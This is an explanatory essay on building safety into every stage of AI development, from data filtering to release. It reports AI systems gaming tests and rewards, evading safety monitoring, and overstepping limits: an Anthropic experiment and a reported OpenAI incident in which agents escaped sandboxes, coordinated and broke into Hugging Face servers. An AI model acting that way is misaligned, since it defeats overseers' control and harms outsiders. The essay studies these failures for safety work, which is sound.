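# Making AI safety a routine part of every stage of development and deployment: the reasons and the obstacles

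## What it means to make safety part of every stage

AI safety is the work of preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence systems. Commentators often separate it from work on capabilities (what a system can do), and companies often give it to a specialist team. Another view is that safety belongs in every step of building and running a system, from choosing training data to monitoring the released product, and that the people who carry out each step should do much of the safety work themselves.

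The argument mostly concerns general-purpose models, which can write text and code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser.

### The stages of a model's life

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, describes development as a series of stages that often overlap and sometimes involve different developers. Suppose a company wants to develop a model called Linnet and sell it as a general assistant. Linnet would go through eight stages: data selection, pre-training, post-training, testing, internal deployment, release, operation and withdrawal.

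During data selection, developers collect and clean text and other material, much of it from the internet. Filtering can reduce harmful content, protect privacy and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Suppose the data team has to decide whether to keep a few hundred papers on making viruses spread more easily. Linnet may learn something from them that every later safeguard has to hold back, but it may be less useful to vaccine researchers without them.

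Pre-training is the first and longest phase of training. Linnet learns to predict very large amounts of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. This takes a great deal of processing power, or compute. The developers choose how large a model to train, whether to pause and examine partly trained versions, and how tightly to guard the weights, since a thief who copies them can run Linnet without the company's safeguards.

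After pre-training, Linnet continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training shapes how it behaves. Engineers fine-tune Linnet on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards whatever earns a higher score. Sometimes the score reflects which of several answers people preferred. This is useful because, as *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) explains, people find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one on complex language tasks.

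The scoring rule strongly affects what Linnet learns. If the engineers reward Linnet whenever its code passes automatic tests, it can score well by writing good code or by altering the tests. Altering the tests would be reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task properly. A model trained on a careless rule may end up poorly aligned. Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching.

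Testing consists of evaluations, which measure what a model can do or how it tends to behave. In red-teaming, a kind of evaluation, testers act as malicious users. The company has to choose which dangers to look for, how hard to probe for them, what result would stop the project, and where to run the tests. One option is a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from outside systems. This isolation matters because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) points out, models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training.

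Then the company's own staff start to use Linnet, often before any public release. The important decisions at this stage, called internal deployment, concern permissions. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's safety policy of November 2026, OpenAI's employees can give a model at this stage access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, and the company acknowledges that this raises the risk. Several laboratories disclosed incidents in 2026 that happened before any release, which suggests that even an unreleased model can do damage.

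At release, the company decides who may use Linnet, how they can access it and which safeguards apply. It might offer the model only through its own servers, with classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers), or publish the weights for anyone to run. Other businesses then build on Linnet. For example, a firm that makes booking software for clinics might add it to its product. That makes the firm a downstream developer, which depends on a model it did not train and may not be able to inspect.

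Operation is the long stage after release, when the company watches for misuse and malfunction and issues updates. Some companies defend early release by arguing that real use exposes problems no test would find. In this practice, which they call iterative deployment, they release systems, learn from the problems that appear, and improve safeguards in response. It depends on somebody deciding what to record, how fast to react, and whether an updated Linnet must be tested again. The last stage is withdrawal, when the company must give the clinics time to switch and decide whether to store the weights securely or delete them. If it published the weights at release, it cannot withdraw them.

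Real projects rarely follow this list in order. A bad test result may send Linnet back to post-training, and staff may be using one version while another is still in training.

### Which harms count

"Safety" here covers four kinds of harm. Linnet might cause an accident, such as deleting a clinic's records while tidying a database. A criminal might use it to write malicious software. It might harm its own users by giving dangerous advice to someone in distress or leaking private details. The fourth kind is loss of control, in which a system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it.

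Companies' formal safety commitments tend to concentrate on severe harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers offensive hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against limiting the field of AI safety to catastrophes. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, so work on bias, privacy and economic harm counts alongside work on terrorism and autonomous systems. They think the definition matters because a field's boundaries affect who works together, which research people take seriously and which experts politicians hear.

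People can accept the argument about timing without settling that dispute. A researcher worried about engineered viruses and one worried about leaked medical records both need the data team to review Linnet's training material before pre-training starts. They will still compete for the team's hours, and the argument for early safety work doesn't determine how to divide those hours.

### Two ways to organise the work

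In integrated safety, the people who do each stage's ordinary work also do its safety work, and specialists support and check them, whereas in add-on safety a separate team does most of the safety work, mainly on a finished or nearly finished model.

In an add-on arrangement, the engineers write the scoring rule, train Linnet for some weeks and hand over the result. The safety team then discovers that Linnet edits the tests, and the company has to choose between patching the behaviour, repeating the training and living with the fault. In an integrated arrangement, the engineer who writes the rule and a specialist both try to cheat it before the run begins, and somebody reads samples of Linnet's work during training. The add-on arrangement does have advantages, because a separate team can concentrate scarce expertise and has less at stake in the launch date.

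Real companies mix the two. OpenAI, for example, has claimed safety measures "at every stage of the model's life cycle". Its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a submission to an international reporting scheme, gives examples that include aligning the model to human preferences in post-training, red-teaming the result, and then monitoring and enforcement in the product. Such a list shows that the company does something at each stage but not who does it, and a separate team could in principle carry out every item.

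The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* combines a check near the end of the process with requirements during development. When a model reaches the capability level that OpenAI labels High, the company may not deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For the level above, Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, and senior management approves or rejects the recommendations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes protections for three periods: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and defences against misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders have access.

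Whichever arrangement a company prefers, it needs a way to stop a model between stages. A stage review is a point that a model may not pass until it meets stated safety conditions. The reviewers might ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AI developers lack the long experience with such arguments that the aviation and nuclear power industries have. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing any frontier RL run, but it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Reviews and documents also depend on what staff are willing to report. Safety culture usually means the shared habits and expectations that determine whether people in an organisation raise, hear and act on safety concerns.

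### The bridge analogy

The best-known argument for integrated safety is a comparison with civil engineering. Stuart Russell, co-author of the most popular AI textbook, has remarked that civil engineers speak of "building bridges", not "building bridges that don't fall down", because it is understood that a bridge should stand up. He wants AI researchers to treat good alignment with human wishes the same way, as part of what it means to build an AI system. *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) reports that Russell has suggested retiring the term "AI safety research" if this view is right.

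The bridge comparison is also linked to Pushmeet Kohli, then a research leader at the AI company DeepMind, through a podcast interview. The interviewer, Wiblin, brought it up, having heard it from someone he could no longer name, and Kohli replied, "Yeah, absolutely." Kohli's own comparison was a drive around the world. A driver without a seatbelt will probably be fine over one kilometre, but the people who finish the whole circuit will tend to be those who buckled up. Suppose, for illustration, that each kilometre carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious crash. The chance of at least one in 40,000 kilometres is then 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^40,000, or about 33 per cent. Kohli concluded that safety work enables the technology, and he rejected the common description of it as a tax. However, a company absorbed in its next launch may see itself as a driver going only one kilometre.

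Kohli also had a more technical reason. Engineers tell a machine-learning system what they want largely through examples, and the examples never cover everything. Every practitioner, whether or not they work on safety, therefore faces the question of whether the system has learned the intention or memorised the examples. This is known as the problem of generalisation. Kohli mentioned image-recognition systems that score very well but label a school bus an ostrich after a slight change to the picture, which is both a quality defect and a safety defect.

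All of this assumes that a product has to be safe to count as working. The assumption fits accidents well, since a Linnet that wipes a clinic's records has plainly failed as a booking assistant. Misuse is harder to fit in, because if Linnet writes excellent malware for a criminal, it has done what its user asked and the harm falls on somebody else. Loss of control is an intermediate case. No owner wants a system that nobody can correct, but the defect could stay hidden while the product sells.

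Bridge builders already know how to make bridges stand, but Russell himself calls alignment a difficult unsolved problem, so there is no method yet that a company could ask its ordinary engineers to apply. This is a reason to keep specialists, as DeepMind did. At the time of the interview, Kohli's team worked on the failures of present systems, and a sister team worked on the harder problems that DeepMind expected from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to handle almost any task. Kohli also acknowledged that the right amount of caution depends on context, with more freedom for a proof of concept than for a system in a safety-critical job.

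### Hazards, threats and barriers

The bridge analogy gives a reason to integrate safety but doesn't show how to do it. The bow-tie diagram, a tool used by safety engineers, comes closer. The unwanted event is in the center, a hazard and the threats that could turn it into the event are on the left, and the consequences are on the right. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent the event, and those on the right are meant to limit the damage.

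In AI, the hazard is misalignment, meaning that Linnet has learned a different goal from the one its developers intended. This causes serious harm only if Linnet also pursues the goal effectively (optimisation) and has some means of affecting the world (influence). Developers can put barriers against each.

- Against misalignment, they can train Linnet on inputs that attackers might use to fool it, flag inputs unlike anything in its training, or use interpretability methods, which try to work out what a model is computing internally.
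- Against optimisation, they can limit compute or build a system that stops at "good enough". This can fail, since the surest way to reach a modest target may be to overshoot it massively.
- Against influence, they can use sandboxes and narrow permissions, or decline to release the model. A sandbox fails if the model breaks out or a person lets it out.
- After an event, they can fall back on an off switch or on correcting the model's goals, provided that the model does not resist.

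Data engineers see the training material, infrastructure staff maintain the sandbox, product managers set permissions and operations staff control the off switch. Because no single team controls all of these, each group needs to ask what could go wrong, what would prevent it and what happens if that safeguard fails, and then write the answers down where others can challenge them.

Any safeguard can fail, so developers use several. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its Second Key Update, describes growing use of this strategy, called defence in depth, with safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through. Spreading safeguards across stages helps to the extent that it makes them fail for different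 reasons; a data filter and an output classifier are less likely to share a flaw than two output classifiers.

The scheme has drawbacks. It imposes an "alignment tax", an extra burden that, without regulation, only willing developers take on. None of the barriers would reliably hold against a system far more capable than people. Once a safety measure becomes a requirement, developers may optimise for the measure and fill the safety section of a paper with boilerplate, although box-ticking can still prevent some accidents. A team that has completed its checklist may also stop looking for failures the checklist omits. Heavy precautions around a harmless image classifier invite ridicule. The diagram also runs in a line from cause to effect, whereas failures in complex systems can arise from interactions between parts.

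A company will find it hard to refuse to release a model after paying for years of development, even though refusing looks like the last chance to prevent harm. Refusing also works only if the danger starts at release, and a model in reinforcement learning already acts while it learns.

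## Why training choices are hard to correct afterwards

A company that finds a fault in a finished model can train the model further, and the fault will often disappear from the tests. The extra training may have removed the cause, or it may have taught the model to behave differently while the cause remains. In the second case, the fault can return when somebody trains the model again or words a request in an unusual way. The technical case for starting safety work early depends on how often later fixes leave the cause in place, which seems to differ between what a model knows and how it tends to behave.

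### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model learns most of its facts in pre-training, so the most direct way to keep it from learning something is to remove the relevant text beforehand. But nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, and a crude search for alarming words would also remove a lot of harmless science.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data in two steps. A language model drew up a list of terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 biology documents, and a simple program searched the training set for them. About 92 per cent of the pre-training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and were kept without further checks. A small classifier could then examine the rest and try to separate text relevant to biological weapons from ordinary biology. Because the classifier, which needed more computing, handled only a small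 fraction of the text, filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing that went into training. In the final phase of training, the word list alone removed 9.4 per cent of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0 per cent. If Linnet's data team used only the word list, it would discard a good deal more biology that vaccine researchers might want.

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). One model was trained on all the text and the others on filtered text. The team then tested them on public multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. They had to fix the test first, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent. On the version that was hardest to game, in which the model scores each answer without being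 shown the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge did not decline.

Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training, did about as well as filtering as long as nobody altered the model. It retrains a model so that harmful material scrambles its internal processing. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing biology, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models with only the later safeguards. Even further training on general text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

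The result with harmless text matters because businesses routinely adapt models to their own material. The clinic-software firm could train Linnet on old booking conversations and unintentionally weaken a safeguard it didn't know about.

### Why later safeguards can be shallow

A common explanation is that fine-tuning changes how a model uses its abilities but leaves the abilities mostly intact. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research that describes the change as a "wrapper" around what the model already knows. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model can learn to open with a refusal and still be able to give the harmful answer, and later training can erode the refusal.

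A filtered model has much less hidden knowledge to uncover, so anyone who wants that knowledge in the model has to teach it, which takes suitable text as well as computing power. The benchmark and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, so the text may be the main constraint. Still, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. A person equipped to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more.

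Filtering also doesn't stop the model from using information in the prompt. When the researchers supplied a paper's abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered questions well. Circuit breaking blocked much of this, so each method covered a weakness of the other, but no defence the team tested withstood further training combined with supplied text. Filtering therefore protects less if Linnet can search the web, although a person with the same search engine could find the material without Linnet.

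The results may not hold at larger scale, because the experiments used one subject and fairly small models. They also measured factual recall, which is some way short of the ability to make a weapon. The team tried adding fabricated biology to the training text, hoping to obscure the real information, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject.

### Teaching behaviour in pre-training

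Behaviour is harder to filter out of training data, because almost any text might contribute to it. Maini and colleagues therefore rewrote much of the harmful text they found instead of deleting it. For example, they rewrote a web page offering old postcards of a lynching in Minnesota as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They also turned harmful passages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why, and marked some unsafe passages with a warning tag.

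Attacks on the safeguards of the resulting model, which has 1.7 billion weights, succeeded 8.4 per cent of the time, down from 38.8 per cent. The model kept its scores on standard language tests but became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. The package has so many components that a data team can learn little from the drop in successful attacks about which one to adopt.

Filtering out harmful text seems to offer little protection here on its own. When O'Brien and colleagues examined models from the same project, filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to later tampering. In other experiments, including Maini and colleagues' own, filtered models could be easier to attack in some ways even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the reason is the difference between knowledge and tendencies. A virus's properties appear in a small set of documents,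 and a model that never reads those documents cannot easily work the properties out. Rudeness or willingness to help a criminal requires no precise facts, and a model may need to have seen some bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether a model learns how to behave as an AI from what people write about AI. The internet has plenty of stories about machines that deceive their makers. A model that is trained on these stories and then told "You are an AI assistant" might behave like the machines in them.

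Researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion weights, varying only the text about AI in the training data. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text with about 1 per cent machine-written documents added, which for one model were about AIs behaving badly and for the other about AIs facing the same temptations and behaving well. The researchers then gave the models 4,174 dilemmas with two options each. In one dilemma, an AI designing its successor can follow the developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to its own values.

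| Text about AI in training | Bad option, scenarios covered by the added documents | Bad option, scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The held-back scenarios are the better test because the team wrote no documents for them. In those scenarios, the good examples worked and the bad examples had no measurable effect. The added documents therefore give fairly weak support to the idea that stories about villainous AIs make AIs behave badly, though removing ordinary discussion of AI did help.

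The good effects lasted through post-training, which was the same for all four models. When a prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, which doesn't fit a simple account in which bad examples contaminate a model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

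Choosing between two written options is very different from acting over many hours with real tools. The post-training also included no reinforcement learning, which can introduce faults of its own.

### How a rewarded shortcut spreads

Suppose that Linnet's engineers miss the loophole that lets it alter the tests. The damage could spread from there as follows.

1. In one of many attempts at a coding task, Linnet edits the test and earns full marks. Training makes such attempts more likely, but the score carries no information about why this one did well.
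2. Several lessons fit the evidence. Linnet might learn to edit that particular file, to look for whatever determines the score and change it, or to treat instructions as less important than the score.
3. Other flawed tasks have different loopholes. Editing the same file no longer helps, but hunting for whatever determines the score does, so training favours the broader lesson.
4. The same weights handle all of Linnet's work, so the broader lesson can affect jobs that have nothing to do with the original test.

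There is better evidence that such spreading happens than there is for this explanation of it. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a previously well-behaved model to write insecure code. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the research, reports that the model then suggested expired medicines to a bored user and gave money-making tips that involved theft and violence. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Better pre-training may not prevent it, since Tice and colleagues looked for a protective effect and found none.

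The insecure code was deliberately bad training data, which leaves open whether ordinary training could have the same effect. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, addressed this in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pre-trained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments, each made up of a task and its files, tools and scoring rule. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the company had used these environments in developing Claude, and that the trained model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so.

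Because of the hints, the study is poor evidence about how often models discover the cheats themselves, though it is still good evidence about what may happen once a model cheats.

According to The Decoder's headline, strict instructions against cheating made the sabotage and lying worse. One plausible reason is that training rewarded the model for doing what its instructions forbade, which also gave it practice in ignoring instructions. Tice and colleagues describe inoculation prompting, in which developers give the unwanted behaviour an explicit context during training so that the model is less likely to show it in other contexts. They count it among the best available defences against emergent misalignment. It limits the spread of the behaviour but does not correct the faulty scoring rule.

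### Anthropic's flawed-environment experiment

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a more direct test. The company took 80 real RL environments in which a model had cheated during training or which reviewers had found to be open to cheating. It deliberately trained a large, capable Opus-class model on them, then placed it in simulated emergencies and security tests. Another language model simulated every outside system, so no real systems were at risk.

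The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked the simulated infrastructure of the company and of others. It was willing to tamper with its reward function, the program that computes its score. It gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it, and it repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat. Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on a version of the model from before the extra training and on several of its released models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is the strongest part of the experiment because the two versions differ only in that training.

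According to Astral Codex Ten, the model was no worse than an ordinary Opus model on tasks that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For instance, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but it would do such things if a prompt said that its answer would be graded and the grader was plainly visible. The bad behavior had spread to other graded tasks, but the model had not become broadly malicious like the insecure-code model.

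This is some comfort, but perhaps not much for a model that works as an agent, because ordinary work is full of things that resemble graders, such as automatic tests, service targets and a manager's checklist. A booking assistant with a target for filled appointments might be affected.

A training set made up entirely of flawed environments is also a worst case. Anthropic hypothesizes that leftover flaws in training were at least partly responsible when its own models breached outside systems during tests in 2026. It does not claim that cheating in training is the only cause of those breaches or of misalignment in general.

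### Flaws in ordinary training runs

How common are flawed environments when nobody is collecting them on purpose? Anthropic's account of its own training gives an unusually specific answer.

Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat for reward until late in the model's training. It built classifiers to catch such behaviour and later an automated review of every training environment, but by spring 2026 its teams were producing environments faster than the system could vet them. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

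In April Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments it had been using. Some were open to reward hacking, while others did not work properly or had the wrong settings. None went back into training until it was fixed. Some of the broken tasks probably only wasted computing, but a task with no honest solution can also be dangerous, because a model can earn reward on it only by cheating.

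Under the repaired process, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training, and other flaws went undetected. In September 2026 Anthropic also said that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed, and that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance. Early safety work is itself unreliable, which is a reason not to treat it as a substitute for later checks.

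In February, Anthropic staff noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" during RL training, on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It had picked up the habit from other environments whose prompts did include a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Early detection allowed Anthropic to discard three days of training, return to a copy saved before the habit had formed, and change the environments.

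No amount of further training gives quite the same result as going back to a saved copy. The copy in this case had never learned the habit, so there was nothing to suppress. Staff also noticed the behaviour soon enough to connect it with particular training environments. If they had found stray notes to an imaginary reviewer in a finished model, they would have had trouble explaining them.

### Late corrections that worked

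A few of the experiments above suggest that some faults can be corrected well late in training. Anthropic found that training environments designed to teach alignment can substantially reduce reward hacking. Tice and colleagues also varied when they added their good examples. Models trained on them throughout pre-training chose the bad option 13.2 per cent of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2 per cent for models trained on them only in an extra stage at the end, about the last 1 per cent of pre-training.

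The late version used roughly a tenth as much added text, and a developer could apply it to an existing model without starting again. Each full run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip, even at this modest size, so a difference of two percentage points would rarely justify a restart. Both versions lowered the models' average score on seven tests of general ability by a few points. Tice and colleagues present pre-training as a place to work on alignment, and judging by their figures, much of that work can probably wait until pre-training is nearly over.

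The most ambitious work supporting late repair is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten familiar faults in small models that other organisations had already trained and released. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), leaking private information and reward hacking. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, try it for about half an hour on a single processor and check the model's score. Groups of five agents worked for up to two days, sharing results as they went.

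The reported methods reduced all ten faults on tests that the agents had never seen, without significantly lowering scores on three tests of general ability. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The rules barred the agents from copying answers from a stronger model, and most methods trained the model on selected or corrected samples of its own output. This suggests why repairing a model's tendencies can be easier than keeping it ignorant. The model could often already produce the better behaviour, and late training only had to make it more frequent.

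In a further experiment, closer to commercial practice, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best set of roughly 2,400 examples brought the early version to 65 per cent on an alignment audit. The released model, which had received the full training, scored 72 per cent. Published training recipes for other models use hundreds of thousands of comparisons or more.

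This result is impressive, but three details weaken it as evidence for leaving alignment until late. The early version had already had some alignment-related training. The agent chose its winning examples by their score on the audit, so the 65 per cent partly measures how well it had prepared for that audit. The released model also still did better than the agent's version.

Repairs aimed at a single benchmark did not generalise, so the agents needed several different measures of each fault. Fixing one fault can also worsen another. The agents themselves needed monitoring for cheating, which was one of the faults they were meant to repair. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly cases where an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

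A more basic restriction, stated in the paper's title, is that a late repair needs a *well-characterised* fault, one that somebody has noticed, defined and learned to measure. Some serious faults may appear only in tasks that last for days, where testing would be too slow for the quick trial and error used in this study. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether their repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where new cheating tends to arise.

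### Which faults need early work

The clearest case is dangerous knowledge in a model whose weights the company plans to publish. Safeguards added later are too easy to remove, and the company cannot recall the copies. If Linnet's weights are going to be published, the company has to decide before pre-training whether to include the virus papers.

The case for filtering the training data is weaker if Linnet will run only on the company's servers, because the company can screen requests and answers and control who may train the model further. Filtering still adds protection that does not depend on catching every bad request. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a provider leaves sensitive material out of the model but lets trusted users, such as the vaccine researchers, give it access to a separate database containing the papers they need.

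Developers also need to work on faulty scoring rules early, which here means before and during reinforcement learning, not in pre-training. A patch at the end of training addresses only the kinds of cheating that somebody has noticed. The loophole still rewards the other kinds, and it will still be there for the next model. Developers can go back to a saved copy only if someone is reading the model's work early in the run.

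Late correction is reasonable for familiar faults that have several good tests, such as sycophancy or unsupported claims. A company that restarted pre-training to fix them would probably be wasting its money. A developer can also wait until near the end of pre-training to add the general disposition that Tice and colleagues tried to instil, and lose little by waiting.

Faults that nobody has recognised remain difficult to correct. Late repair cannot target them, and early work may miss them too, but staff who monitor the training run at least have a chance to see a strange habit alongside the task that produced it. Otherwise, the balance between early work and late repair depends on an experiment that neither Tice and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues carried out. It would involve repairing a model's tendencies, putting the model through months of demanding reinforcement learning, and checking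 whether the old behaviour comes back.

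## Why risk begins before a model is released

Correcting a fault late is safe only if the faulty model does no serious harm in the meantime. For most products, this is a reasonable assumption. A bad brake line endangers hardly anyone until somebody drives the car on a public road, so the manufacturer can test the finished car before approving it or sending it back to the workshop.

Many proposals for governing AI call for developers to build a system first and then check that it is safe before release. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) called this the product safety model and gave the example of a US Department of Defense diagram in which formal evaluation comes only after a system's development. The model works if the final check is reliable and nothing dangerous happens before it. Korzekwa argued that advanced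 AI meets neither condition.

His doubts about the check came from systems that had passed tests for the wrong reasons. A simulated robot, trained on human feedback to grasp an object, learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only looked as if the robot was grasping the object. In another case, a researcher studying simulated organisms measured each mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated those that reproduced faster. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there.

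A model may also be dangerous before it is inspected. A system that is good at real-world tasks needs information about the world and some ability to plan. Access to more systems helps with many goals, so a capable model may look for access that nobody gave it. Its developers may be unable to contain it, because it could exploit a flaw in the equipment or persuade a person to help, and they may not notice the attempt. The product safety model gives influence only to systems that have passed inspection, so it does not protect the public from a system that takes influence during development.

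In 2023, the evidence that risk begins before release was thin. Korzekwa cited theoretical work, a game-playing program that had exploited a bug to collect points, and research on extracting data from computers with no network connection. He also allowed that product-safety rules might be useful in combination with other rules, and he did not propose a replacement. A much more direct piece of evidence appeared in July 2026.

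### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. The company runs such tests before release to decide which safeguards a model will need. The agents being tested worked in sandboxes, and OpenAI intended each to work alone, without access to the open internet. Some escaped the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

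Two models took part in the incident, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a small number of employees used it, and the company never meant to release it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers but was running with reduced safeguards.

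A release review would not have helped with either model. The research model was never going to reach that review. A decision to release GPT-5.6 Sol covers the model with its safeguards, but the test used the model without them.

The trouble began during training. In May, agents in RL runs could not finish some tasks because a file was out of reach, and they started leaving notes for one another on a shared internal system. By 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed, and OpenAI now concedes that it could have responded sooner, as Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, broke into the system that held the original, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI later reviewed one of the runs that produced the research model and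 found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them as training went on. The rewarded shortcut spread in an ordinary training run, for which nobody had deliberately collected flawed environments.

In early July the agents' activity knocked out the shared system. OpenAI repaired it, wiping the notes as a side effect, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had set up a new message board and reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July, connected the two events on 20 July, and disclosed its involvement the next day.

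*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based partly on anonymous sources, said OpenAI took about a week to notice. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not name any. According to the dates OpenAI later published, the company discovered that its own agents might be involved nine days after the break-in began.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of these joined the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in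 the attack.

Agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually stuck on an impossible task, where nobody could have exploited the weakness they were supposed to use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives figures that fit this. None of the company's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

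METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the grading program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to generate the answers themselves. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to check how they had obtained an answer as well as whether it was right, and they hoped that Hugging Face held clues about it. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day, and the attack gained them no points. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions as a motive, though it also describes the agents' fixation on the grader.

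Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but most joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent took part, though some perhaps only briefly. Their stated reasons included helping their "peers". A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the break-in told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

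This partly supports Korzekwa's argument. The agents sought access that nobody had given them, and some of the harm fell on outsiders, even though OpenAI had no plans to release the main model. But the agents were pursuing a test score. A model can do this kind of damage without any larger goal, which makes the problem less sinister but harder to rule out, because almost any difficult task could lead a model to do the same.

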